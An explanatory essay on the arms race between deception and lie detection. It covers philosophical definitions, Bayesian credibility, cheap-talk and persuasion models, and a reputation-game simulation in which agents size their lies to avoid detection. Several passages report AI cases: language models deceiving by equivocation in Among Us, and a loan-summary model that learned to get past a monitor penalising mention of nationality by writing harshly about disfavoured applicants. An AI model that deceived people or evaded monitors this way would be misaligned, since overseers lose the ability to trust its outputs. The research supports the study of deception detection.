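# The arms race between deception and detection among agents that model each other's beliefs

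## What counts as deceiving, detecting and modelling another's beliefs?

A speaker, the agent that sends a message, can gain when a listener, the agent that receives it, comes to believe something false. The listener gains by telling honest messages from dishonest ones. Each does better when it models the other's mind accurately. A speaker that knows what the listener already believes can choose a falsehood that fits those beliefs, and a listener that knows what the speaker believes and wants can notice when a message fits the speaker's goals better than the speaker's beliefs. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists study deception and detection in people, fireflies and software, and all ask whether the two skills keep improving in response to each other or reach a stable level.

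Two travellers, Pavel and Trofim, are on a train from Moscow. Pavel is going to Pinsk but would rather not reveal it. When Trofim asks where he is going, Pavel answers "Minsk". Trofim has caught Pavel lying before, so he may not believe him.

Pavel's answer is a lie, a message that misstates what the speaker believes and is sent in order to be believed. If Trofim believes it, Pavel has also deceived him. The message's credibility is the probability Trofim gives to this answer being honest, while Pavel's reputation with Trofim is how honest Trofim takes him to be in general. If Pavel chose "Minsk" because he knew Trofim had seen a Minsk guidebook in his bag, he was using a theory of mind, a model of what another agent believes, wants or intends. That would also make his lie a targeted lie, one based on an estimate of what the listener already believed.

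### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A statement that meets these conditions is a lie even if the other person doesn't believe it.

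A lie does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner's statement is true even though he lied.

Deceiving requires success, but it does not require a lie or even a statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true but misleading, because she had a date with Valentino the night before. Someone can also deceive a thief by packing a bag in view of him, so that he thinks the house will be empty. Silence can deceive too, though philosophers disagree about whether merely keeping someone ignorant counts.

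The gap between the two concepts affects how much deception researchers count. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language models play every role in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a hidden minority tries to mislead the other players. The deception they found was mostly equivocation, vague or hedged talk that leaves room for denial. Outright falsification was rare, so a detector that looked only for false statements would have found very little.

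### Does a deceiver have to mean it?

Most philosophers define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that this definition excludes much of the deception in the animal kingdom. Fireflies and butterflies, for example, evolved to mislead their predators or prey, but presumably don't intend to. Several researchers have therefore adopted a functional definition, under which a signaller deceives if it benefits from misleading the receiver.

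Research on software agents is divided in the same way. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the first believes is false, in pursuit of a further goal. They also require the deceiver to have a model of its target's mind. Without one, they hold, the target's false belief merely results from an action chosen without deceptive reasoning. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), deception by a language model likewise requires both a deceptive intention and the matching behaviour.

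On the other side, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, drop intention altogether. They call a signal deceptive under three conditions:

- the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- that action is a reasonable response to what the receiver now believes;
- what the receiver now believes is out of line with what the signaller believes.

The third condition drops the requirement that the signaller intend to deceive, but an observer still has to know what the signaller believes. Functional definitions must also rule out cases where the receiver is misled by mistake or mere accident, as Fallis and Lewis insist in a passage quoted in *functional analysis of human deception*. Chen and colleagues do this by asking whether the signal *systematically* induces false beliefs to the signaller's advantage. That seems right, but it makes deception a property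 of a pattern, which is harder to identify from a single message.

Intention matters when judging whether software deceives because it is the hardest part to establish and it changes what a detector should look for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses levels of deception drawn from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its appearance. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, which is a conditioned response. A poker player bluffs to influence the opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else.

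The middle and top rungs can look identical from outside. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then decided on from the summaries. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

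One way to test whether an agent is modelling a target's beliefs is to change those beliefs and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not modelling the owner. The test is harder to apply to language models, because a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model believes, making the "lie" an honest report.

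At least for contests between software agents, it is sensible to define deception by its effect. An agent deceives when, for its own benefit, it causes another agent to hold a false belief, whether by a lie or by other means such as omission or a misleading truth. Experiments can then test whether the deceiver did this by modelling the other agent. Deception is easier to study in simulations than in language models, because the programmer can store each agent's belief as a number and compare the message with it.

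### Levels of theory of mind

Sarkadi and colleagues represent a theory of mind as a belief about a belief, such as Pavel believing that Trofim believes something is true. These beliefs can nest, and the level of theory of mind is how many times they do. The following example shows how Pavel chooses his answer at three levels.

- Level 0, which models no mind: "The last time I said 'Minsk', nobody followed me."
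- Level 1, which models the other's beliefs: "Trofim saw the guidebook and thinks I am going to Minsk, so he will accept 'Minsk'."
- Level 2, which models the other's model of oneself: "Trofim thinks I am a liar, so if I say 'Pinsk' he will conclude that I am going to Minsk."

The level-2 plan is a double bluff, which Pavel carries out by telling the truth. The example comes from an old joke that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, in which Trofim sees through the bluff. He calls Pavel a liar for saying "Pinsk" to make him think of Minsk, when Trofim knows that Pavel is going to Pinsk. Trofim is reasoning at level 3, one above Pavel. A higher level is an advantage only if it suits the opponent. If Trofim had trusted Pavel, the true statement would have given away Pavel's destination.

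A deceiver can also be unsure of its model of the target's mind. Sarkadi and colleagues have the deceiver estimate its chance of success by multiplying two probabilities, one for its reading of the target's trust and one for its confidence in that model. A cautious deceiver attempts deception only if the product is at least 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72, so the cautious agent stays honest, while a reckless agent with a threshold of 0.25 attempts the deception.

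### How far to believe a message

Trofim's habit of believing the opposite of what Pavel says works only because the joke has two towns. If the line had twenty stations, knowing that "Minsk" was a lie would rule out only one of them. More often, a doubtful listener has to decide how much weight to give a message.

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) gives a rule for this, which its simulated agents use as they gossip about one another's honesty. The rule needs two numbers. The first is the speaker's reputation, x, which is the listener's estimate of how often the speaker is honest. In the simulation, a listener that attributes m honest statements and n lies to a speaker sets x = (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), so a stranger starts at 0.5 and a speaker with eight honest statements and no lies has a reputation of 0.9.

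The second number, the likelihood ratio R, is the probability of the observed message if it is a lie divided by its probability if it is honest. The message includes anything the listener notices along with the words. Most liars in the simulation "blush" one time in ten, and honest speakers never do. R is therefore infinite when the speaker blushes and 0.9 when the speaker doesn't, which is very weak evidence of honesty.

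Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then combines the two. Before the message, the odds that the speaker is being honest are x to (1 − x). The message divides those odds by R. Turned back into a probability, the credibility of the message is

y = 1 / (1 + R(1/x − 1)).

A listener half believes a speaker when y = 1/2. The equation then reduces to R = x/(1 − x), which gives the third column below. The last column shows the result when three speakers send the same slightly suspicious message, which is three times as probable if it is a lie as if it is true.

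| Speaker's record with this listener | Reputation x | R at which the listener half believes | Credibility y when R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 lies, no honest statements | 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.04 |
| No record | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 honest statements, no lies | 0.9 | 9 | 0.75 |

So the most reputable speaker can send a message 81 times more suspicious than the least reputable speaker can before the listener's belief drops to a half. The listener is reasoning soundly, and this gives liars a reason to want a good reputation.

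The rule also shows what a perfect lie would be. If lies and honest messages look exactly alike, R equals 1 and y equals x, so the listener learns nothing from the message about whether it is a lie and must rely on reputation alone. A speaker improves its lies by bringing R closer to 1, while a listener improves its detection by finding features of the message that move R away from 1. This assumes that the listener has the correct R. A listener that is wrong about how liars construct their lies can believe the wrong people even if it applies the formula correctly.

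### Keeping score

Suppose now that the listener must either accept each message or call it a lie. Its hit rate is the share of lies that it catches. Its false-accusation rate is the share of honest messages that it calls lies. Its accuracy is the share of all messages that it judges correctly. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that the listener can tell lies from honest messages, since a listener that calls every message a lie catches every lie.

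Accuracy can also mislead. For example, a listener might receive 1,000 messages, 20% of them lies, and catch 70% of the lies but wrongly accuse 20% of the honest speakers.

| | Accused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Honest messages | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 300 accusations, 140 (47%) are correct. Most are wrong because honest messages outnumber deceptive ones four to one. The listener's overall accuracy is 78% (780 of 1,000 messages), lower than the 80% it would score by trusting every message.

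The credibility rule gives the same answer. An accusation from this detector has R = 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so with x = 0.8 an accused message still has a credibility of 0.53. Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore believe the speaker despite the accusation. When a fifth of messages are lies, using a detector is more accurate than trusting every message only if its hit rate is more than four times its false-accusation rate.

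The detector can still be useful. Compared with trusting everyone, it catches 140 lies but makes 160 false accusations, which is worthwhile if believing a lie does much more harm than accusing an honest speaker. If half of all messages were lies, the same detector would be 75% accurate, compared with 50% for trusting everyone. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the lies were.

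Any such table also requires knowing which messages were lies. This is often easy to check in a simulation or a game with hidden roles, but Smith and colleagues think researchers cannot yet confidently label the lies that language models tell in real-world use.

### When the contest is an arms race

Deceivers and detectors are in an arms race if each side's improvement makes the other less successful and so rewards the other for improving in turn. Both sides can get better without meeting this condition.

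Enßlin and colleagues give a reason to expect an arms race between lying and detection. A larger lie shifts the listener's opinion more but is easier to notice, so the best size depends on how good the listener is at detection. They conclude that lying and detecting should result from an "antagonistic co-evolution". Their simulation illustrates this idea but does not test it, because they wrote the first few steps of the co-evolution by hand and gave agents strategies that could not evolve during play. Chen and colleagues also describe an arms race, in which efforts to suppress deception in AI systems select for more covert deception.

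The word "so" marks the weakest step, because losing ground does not always make it worthwhile to fight back. Suppose that liars improve until the detector above catches only 40% of lies instead of 70%, with false accusations unchanged. Its accuracy falls to 72%. The listener could look for a better detector, but it could also trust everyone, which would give 80% accuracy, or stop listening to these speakers. If either is a better option than improving detection, the arms race ends.

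Liars can also respond by lying less. If better detection reduces lies to 5% of messages, a detector that still catches 70% of lies and wrongly accuses 20% of honest speakers is right in only 16% of its accusations, so the listener has less reason to keep it. The two sides might then cycle or reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

Improvement in both liars and detectors isn't enough to tell these outcomes apart, since both could improve because they got larger memories. A better test would match new liars against old detectors and old liars against new detectors, then check whether the losing side had anything to gain by improving.

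## Can a lie work on a listener who knows the speaker's incentives?

Game theorists have a reason to doubt that deception can last. A listener who knows what the speaker wants can work out when the speaker would lie, and discount the message accordingly. Suppose Pavel makes half his trips to Pinsk and half to Minsk, but always tells Trofim he is going to Minsk. Once Trofim knows this, he learns nothing from what Pavel says. He still correctly thinks that the two towns are equally likely, so Pavel's lies don't deceive him.

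Pavel can make his lies more believable by telling fewer of them. Over 100 trips, he might say "Minsk" on all 50 trips to Minsk and on 25 of the 50 trips to Pinsk. Two-thirds of his "Minsk" answers are then true, so Trofim believes each one with probability 2/3. On the 25 trips when Pavel lies, Trofim's belief in Minsk moves the wrong way, from 1/2 to 2/3. But 2/3 is correct for the "Minsk" answers as a group, and when Pavel says "Pinsk", Trofim knows it is true. Averaged over all 100 trips, Trofim's belief in Minsk is still 1/2.

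The same holds in any equilibrium, because the listener knows the speaker's strategy and applies Bayes' theorem to it. A lie can mislead a rational listener on occasion, but the speaker cannot make the listener's beliefs wrong on average.

In his lecture *Deceived while Rational* (2019), the economist Vincent Crawford points out that enemies deceive each other, even though in theory their messages should not work at all. If one side's gain is the other's loss, any message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, who would do better to make it uninformative. In equilibrium, the listener therefore ignores the message.

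### When messages cost nothing

Most speakers and listeners have some interests in common. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who partly agrees with the listener and can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. For example, a department head knows what budget a project deserves, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The finance director wants to grant exactly that amount, while the head wants 0.1 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount they want.

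Exact honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the director believed every figure, a head whose project deserved 0.5 would ask for 0.6. If the director learned to subtract 0.1, the head would ask for 0.7.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the speaker divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori had to repair its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021).) In the budget example, the head can say "small" when the project deserves less than 0.3 and "large" when it deserves more. The director then grants the average for that interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A head whose project deserves exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. Heads with smaller projects prefer the small grant and heads with larger projects prefer the large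 one, so none gains by lying.

The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the speaker can reveal. In this example, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the head's bias. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals, while a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one. The only equilibrium is then babbling, in which messages carry no information. Babbling is also an equilibrium when interests are close, because if the director ignores every message, the head has no reason to make them informative, and the director is right to ignore them.

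The head's bias doesn't raise the average budget. With the two intervals above, the average grant is 0.5 (0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65), which is also what the average project deserves. The head and the director would both be better off if the head could prove the exact figure, because the director would stop granting too much to some projects and too little to others.

### When lying is costly

Lying usually has a downside, since an auditor may catch the liar, falsifying the accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added this downside to Crawford and Sobel's model as a penalty that rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie. In the equilibria he studies, speakers exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear.

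Suppose the head in the budget example still wants 0.1 too much, but now incurs a penalty equal to the square of the exaggeration. Kartik's equations then give an exaggeration that starts at zero for the least deserving projects and soon approaches 0.1 as projects become more deserving. A head whose project deserves 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the director grants 0.5. The director is, in Kartik's words, "not systematically deceived", so the head incurs the penalty and gains nothing from the lie. Telling the truth would be worse for the head, because the director would take a claim of 0.5 to mean about 0.4.

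At the top of the scale, heads run out of room to exaggerate. Every head whose project deserves more than about 0.86 claims the maximum of 1, and the director grants them all about 0.93. The director can still work out the exact value of any project below 0.86, and so learns much more than when lying carried no penalty. Kartik finds that claims approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows. As the penalty falls towards zero, claims become extremely inflated and nearly all speakers fall into groups whose members the listener cannot tell apart.

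Kartik also shows that credulous listeners can have an effect similar to a lying cost. If some directors take every claim at face value, a head who claims far too much will get more from them than the head wants. This gives the head a reason to keep claims related to the truth. But the credulous directors really are deceived, which also gives the head a reason to lie to them.

### Hiding among simpler players

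Before the Allies invaded France in 1944, they placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) uses a simplified version of this episode to ask how a costless lie can fool an enemy. It is also puzzling that the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, since an undefended Calais would have been worth more to them than an undefended Normandy.

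Crawford answers that not everyone reasons their way to an equilibrium. Some defenders follow a simple rule, either believing the message or assuming the opposite. Simple attackers expect one of these reactions, so they send whichever message they think will draw the defenders to Normandy, then attack Calais. Sophisticated players know how common each rule is and choose their best response to the whole mix of players, including other sophisticated ones.

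A sophisticated defender cannot tell whether a simple or a sophisticated attacker sent the message. Simple attackers all go to Calais, so the defender should guard Calais if enough attackers are simple. A sophisticated attacker can exploit this by going to Normandy.

The numbers in this example are invented. An undefended Calais is worth 1.5 to the attacker and an undefended Normandy 1, while attacking a defended place gains nothing. Of the defenders, 40% believe the message, 25% assume the opposite, and 35% are sophisticated and guard Calais. The table shows a sophisticated attacker's expected payoff from each plan.

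| Plan | Gain from believers (40%) | Gain from those who assume the opposite (25%) | Gain from sophisticated defenders (35%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten Calais, attack Normandy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Threaten Normandy, attack Calais | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Threaten Normandy, attack Normandy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Threaten Calais, attack Calais | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

The best plan is the one the Allies used, which was to threaten Calais and attack Normandy. It defeats sophisticated defenders as well as those who believe the threat, even though the sophisticated defenders make no mistake. They lose 1 by guarding Calais if the attacker is sophisticated, but they would lose 1.5 by guarding Normandy if the attacker is simple. Guarding Calais is therefore the better choice as long as fewer than 60% of the attackers who threaten Calais are sophisticated.

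If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, a liar can no longer hide this way. Crawford finds that these players then randomise, and the outcome is the same as if nobody had sent a message.

Sophisticated defenders are also safe when they are too rare to be worth targeting. If they made up only 10% of defenders in the example and believers made up 65%, the attacker would do best to threaten Normandy and attack Calais, which the sophisticated defenders would be defending. Crawford likewise finds cases in which sophisticated players exploit simple ones without fooling each other. So a lie can fool a sophisticated listener when sophisticated speakers are rare enough to pass as simple ones and sophisticated listeners are common enough to be worth fooling.

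The best message can also be a double bluff, a truth that the speaker expects the listener to disbelieve. It deceives more listeners than a lie would when more of them assume the opposite of what they hear than believe it. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he waits in ambush. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, assumes the fires are a trick to drive him onto the other road, so he walks into the ambush.

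### Why better detection can produce more lies

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, show that giving a lie detector to a listener who already knows the speaker's incentives may lead the speaker to lie more, with no benefit to the listener.

In a standard model called Bayesian persuasion, the speaker commits in advance to a policy for when to lie, and the listener knows that policy. Suppose a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Of 300 defendants, 90 (30%) are guilty. Without information from the prosecutor, the judge would acquit everyone.

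An honest prosecutor would win 90 convictions, but a dishonest one can win 180 by accusing all 90 guilty defendants and 90 of the 210 innocent ones. This prosecutor lies about 3/7 of the innocent defendants. Half of the accused are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

Now give the judge a detector that catches each lie with probability q and never flags an honest message. If the prosecutor's policy stayed the same, an accusation that the detector didn't flag would be more than 50% likely to be true. The prosecutor can therefore add lies until 90 of them again get past the detector. If L is the share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor accuses, this requires 210 × L × (1 − q) = 90, so

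L = (3/7)/(1 − q).

L reaches 1 when q = 4/7. The prosecutor then accuses every innocent defendant, so no more false accusations are possible. The table shows what happens to the 300 defendants as the detector improves.

| Probability of catching a lie, q | Innocent defendants accused | False accusations that escape detection | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 210 |
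| 1/4 | 120 | 90 | 180 | 210 |
| 1/2 | 180 | 90 | 180 | 210 |
| 4/7 | 210 | 90 | 180 | 210 |
| 3/4 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 240 |

For q up to 4/7, a better detector changes neither the number of convictions nor the number of correct verdicts. The judge gets 210 verdicts right, the same number as by acquitting everyone. If detection costs money, the judge should pay for an improvement only if it raises q above 4/7.

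When q is above 4/7, the judge begins to benefit, but the prosecutor also starts to lie about guilty defendants. At q = 3/4, the prosecutor's best policy is to call 40 of the 90 guilty defendants "innocent". The detector catches 30 of these lies, which proves to the judge that those 30 defendants are guilty. The other 10 are mixed with 10 innocent defendants whom the prosecutor honestly calls "innocent". The judge therefore thinks each of these 20 is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts them all.

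### When the result holds

Min and Ederer's result depends largely on two features of their model. One is that a prosecutor caught lying loses that one conviction but faces no fine and no damage to their reputation. If caught liars were punished, better detection would raise the expected penalty for lying, which in Kartik's model makes claims more honest. Whether better detection leads to more or fewer lies therefore depends partly on whether caught liars are punished.

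The other is commitment. If a prosecutor is free to decide in each case whether to accuse, and the judge believes the accusations, the prosecutor will accuse every innocent defendant, which makes accusations worthless. Min and Ederer report that better detection reduces lying in a model by Dziuda and Salas that has no commitment.

Min and Ederer also study a prosecutor whose commitment holds only some of the time, and find that better detection can then hurt the judge. Suppose the commitment holds in half of the cases and the detector catches 10% of lies. Even if the prosecutor promised complete honesty, the other half would contain too many false accusations for the judge to convict on an accusation. The prosecutor's best option is to call guilty defendants "innocent" and hope the detector exposes the lie. It does so for 9 of the 90 guilty defendants, so the judge reaches 219 correct verdicts.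 If the detector catches 20% of lies, it filters out enough false accusations for the judge to start convicting on the rest. The prosecutor can then lie just enough to keep the judge convicting, and the number of correct verdicts falls back to 210.

A speaker can also evade the detector by being vague. The prosecutor could say "guilty or innocent" about all 90 guilty defendants and 90 innocent ones, and call the other 120 innocent defendants "innocent". Every statement is true, so even a perfect detector finds no lie, and the judge still convicts the first 180.

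In Min and Ederer's model, detection is just as useless when there are three or more possible truths, even if the speaker has to make a specific claim. Exposing a lie rules out only one possibility, as on the train line with twenty stations.

False alarms do hurt the prosecutor, because they make some true accusations look like lies. But as long as false alarms are rare enough and detection is weak, the judge still gains nothing.

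Min and Ederer offer only suggestive real-world evidence. They note that Donald Trump made false claims more often during his presidency as fact-checkers and journalists scrutinized his claims more closely. This fits the model, but many other things changed over those years, and a politician may not be committed to any policy on lying.

Other models also find that easier or better checking doesn't necessarily make speakers more honest. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker addressing a public that can choose to verify what it hears. As verification gets easier, the speaker's optimal public messages become less informative. Once it is easy enough, the speaker moves from persuasion to falsification and then to repression.

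*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a listener who can inspect a claim at a cost and a speaker who cannot commit to a policy. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, speakers with the highest values state them truthfully and precisely, speakers with the lowest values imitate them, and the listener inspects these claims at random. Inspection is worth its cost only if some speakers lie, and low-value speakers could lie freely if the listener never inspected. Lying and checking can therefore coexist indefinitely without either side getting better at it.

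### What lasting deception requires

The prosecutor benefits from lying even though the judge knows how reliable accusations are. The judge knows that half of the people convicted are innocent, but still convicts them because the probability of guilt just meets the threshold. A speaker can therefore keep gaining from lies even when the listener fully understands the speaker's strategy.

A speaker can make the listener's beliefs wrong on average only if the listener misunderstands the speaker's strategy. Suppose the judge has no detector and thinks the prosecutor accuses 90 innocent defendants, when the real number is 150. The judge thinks each accusation is 50% likely to be true, but only 90 of the 240 accusations (37.5%) are. The judge convicts all 240 and reaches 150 correct verdicts, 60 fewer than by ignoring the prosecutor. In equilibrium in these models, a rational listener does no worse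 than by ignoring the speaker.

This kind of error should shrink with experience if the judge eventually learns who was guilty. Crawford accepts that players can learn to play an equilibrium with enough repetition under unchanging conditions, but he thinks people facing a new situation often use simpler reasoning. Deception can therefore last if listeners rarely discover the truth, if speakers change their methods faster than listeners learn them, or if new credulous listeners keep arriving. It can also last while a listener is unsure whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy, as in Sobel's theory of credibility, or while one side reasons more deeply than the other, as happens with some simulated agents.

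## How does a speaker use a model of the listener to build a lie?

In the economists' models, the speaker knows what the listener believes before any message arrives. Most speakers have to estimate those beliefs from what the listener has said, and the listener may have lied too. The reputation game, the simulation by Enßlin and colleagues that supplied the credibility rule, shows how a speaker can make this estimate and use it to build a lie.

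### The rules of the game

Agents in the game talk in pairs about who is honest, and each tries to raise its own reputation as high as it can. An agent starts a conversation by choosing a partner and a topic, which can be any agent, including itself or the partner. Each of the two makes one statement about the topic, and then both revise their opinions. Each statement has some probability of being a lie, which differs between agents. A round ends when every agent has started one conversation, so 300 rounds with three agents contain 1,800 statements.

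An agent stores its opinion of another agent as two counts, honest statements first and lies second. By the reputation formula given earlier, (6, 2) gives an estimated honesty of 7/10, or 0.70. The counts also show how sure the agent is. An opinion of (69, 29) gives 0.70 as well, but a few new statements will hardly change it.

Messages have the same format as opinions, and an honest speaker sends its own counts. Suppose two agents, Pavel and Trofim, are discussing a third, Lev. Trofim thinks that Pavel's opinion of Lev was (6, 2) when they last discussed him, and now Pavel says (8, 2). If Trofim believes this, he adds only the two new honest statements to his own counts, so that he doesn't count the same evidence twice.

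A listener that is unsure about a message should consider both that the speaker was honest and that it lied. But the listener can store only one pair of counts for each agent, so it stores the pair that best approximates the mixture of these possibilities. In one of Enßlin and colleagues' examples, a speaker with counts of (7, 5), and so a reputation of 0.57, boasts that its counts are (23, 1). If the listener is certain this is a lie, it adds one lie to the speaker's record, which lowers the reputation to 0.53. If the listener gives the boast a credibility of 0.57, the reputation rises to 0.69, a gain about three times as large as the loss from being caught. Even a credibility of 0.1 leaves the reputation at about 0.57.

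### Estimating what the listener believes

Each agent also estimates what every other agent believes about each topic, and what that agent wants others to believe. After each message, it updates the first estimate in proportion to the message's credibility, y:

new estimate = y × message + (1 − y) × old estimate.

For example, Pavel might think that Trofim's opinion of Lev is (2, 6) when Trofim says it is (6, 2). If Pavel gives the statement a credibility of 0.75, his new estimate is 0.75 × (6, 2) + 0.25 × (2, 6), which is (5, 3). He uses the remaining weight of 0.25 to update his estimate of what Trofim wants him to believe, which moves a quarter of the way towards (6, 2).

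If Trofim was telling the truth, Pavel's estimate is still too low. A better judge of honesty would have trusted the message more and ended up closer to (6, 2). So being good at detecting lies also helps an agent lie.

The speaker's estimates of its listeners' opinions go out of date if it stops hearing about a topic. In one run, a liar that talked mostly about itself kept telling much the same lies about another agent while the listeners' opinions of that agent changed.

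### Choosing the size of the lie

To build a lie, the speaker takes its estimate of the listener's opinion and shifts it in the direction that suits the speaker:

lie = estimated opinion + a × direction.

The direction is (1, 0) for praise, which adds honest statements, and (0, 1) for criticism, which adds lies. Speakers usually praise themselves and their friends and criticise their enemies. An agent is a friend if its last statement about the speaker was more favourable than the median of what the others last said, and an enemy if it was less favourable. If the topic is neither a friend nor an enemy, the speaker sets a to zero and tells the listener what it thinks the listener already believes. This hides the speaker's own opinion and makes the speaker sound honest.

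A larger a would move the listener's opinion further, but it also makes the message more surprising. Enßlin and colleagues measure surprise by how much information the listener would gain if it replaced its own opinion with the message. (The technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

Suppose Lev is Pavel's friend, Trofim's opinion of him is (6, 2), and Pavel has estimated this correctly. Pavel says (8, 2), which claims an honesty of 0.75 instead of 0.70. If x is Lev's true honesty, Trofim's opinion corresponds to the probability curve 252x⁶(1 − x)², and Pavel's message to 495x⁸(1 − x)². The surprise is the average of the logarithm of the second curve divided by the first, weighted by the second curve:

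surprise = ln(495/252) − 2(1/9 + 1/10 + 1/11) = 0.675 − 0.604 = 0.07.

The unit is the nit, which is about 1.44 bits. The table compares this lie with some larger ones.

| Pavel's message | Honesty claimed for Lev | Surprise to Trofim (nits) |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| (11, 2) | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| (20, 2) | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| (1000, 0) | 0.999 | 15.4 |

Most listeners in the game judge a message against their surprise scale, the size of disagreement they have come to regard as normal. The scale starts at 1 nit, and surprise counts as evidence of a lie when it exceeds about 1.4 times the scale. Pavel could therefore get away with a bigger exaggeration than (8, 2), but Trofim would give (1000, 0) very little credibility.

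The speaker doesn't know the listener's surprise scale, so it uses its own. It multiplies this by 0.3 as a safety margin and by a random number that averages 1 and is usually small. The result is the target surprise, and the speaker chooses *a* to produce it. The randomness makes the lies less predictable and gives them roughly the pattern of surprises that listeners expect from honest speakers. At the start of a game, the average target is 0.3 nits, which would let Pavel say about (11, 2). If the speaker estimates the listener's opinion correctly and the two have the same surprise scale, fewer than 1% of lies are surprising enough to count against the speaker.

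Even a safety factor of 0.3 may not be cautious enough. Enßlin and colleagues report that a smaller one helped liars build higher reputations, though they don't publish those results.

Listeners that never compare a message with their own opinion would accept much larger lies, but speakers in the game don't take advantage of this. They estimate what a listener believes and how honest it is, but not how it detects lies.

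The speaker's own opinion does not affect the lie. If Pavel thinks Lev's counts are (9, 1), the lie of (8, 2) is less flattering than the truth. It is also more believable, since the truth would surprise Trofim by 0.62 nits, nearly nine times as much as the lie would.

### When the estimate is wrong

Pavel's lie of (8, 2) is unsurprising only because Trofim's opinion of Lev really is close to (6, 2). The next table shows what happens if Pavel sends the same message when Trofim's opinion is lower than Pavel thinks.

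| Trofim's actual counts for Lev | Lev's honesty according to Trofim | Surprise when Pavel says (8, 2) (nits) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| (5, 3) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (4, 4) | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| (2, 6) | 0.30 | 4.9 |

An error of 0.1 does little harm, because the lie is still well below 1.4 nits, but an error of 0.2 makes it suspicious. If Trofim's counts are really (2, 6), the message is about 70 times as surprising as Pavel expected.

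If Pavel had known that Trofim's counts were (2, 6), he could have said (3, 6). This would have raised Lev's claimed honesty from 0.30 to 0.36 with a surprise of only 0.11 nits. Pavel would improve Lev's reputation with Trofim by saying that Lev usually lies, but slightly less often than Trofim thinks.

### Does a better model make a better liar?

Enßlin and colleagues tested several versions of the least honest of three agents. The other two were honest 80% and 97% of the time. The "ordinary" version sometimes tells the truth, while the "deceptive" and "clever" versions always lie. The clever version is also better at judging which messages are honest, which should give it more accurate estimates of what the others believe. The table shows the average reputation of each version over 100 runs.

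| Version of the liar | How often it lies | Model of the others | Average reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usually | Standard | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | Always | Standard | 0.4 |
| Clever | Always | More accurate | About 0.4 |

Lying all the time doubled the agent's reputation, but a more accurate model of the others added almost nothing. In a single run with the same sequence of random choices, the better model made the clever agent's lies closer to the listeners' beliefs and less surprising to them than the deceptive agent's lies, but the clever agent still had a slightly lower reputation.

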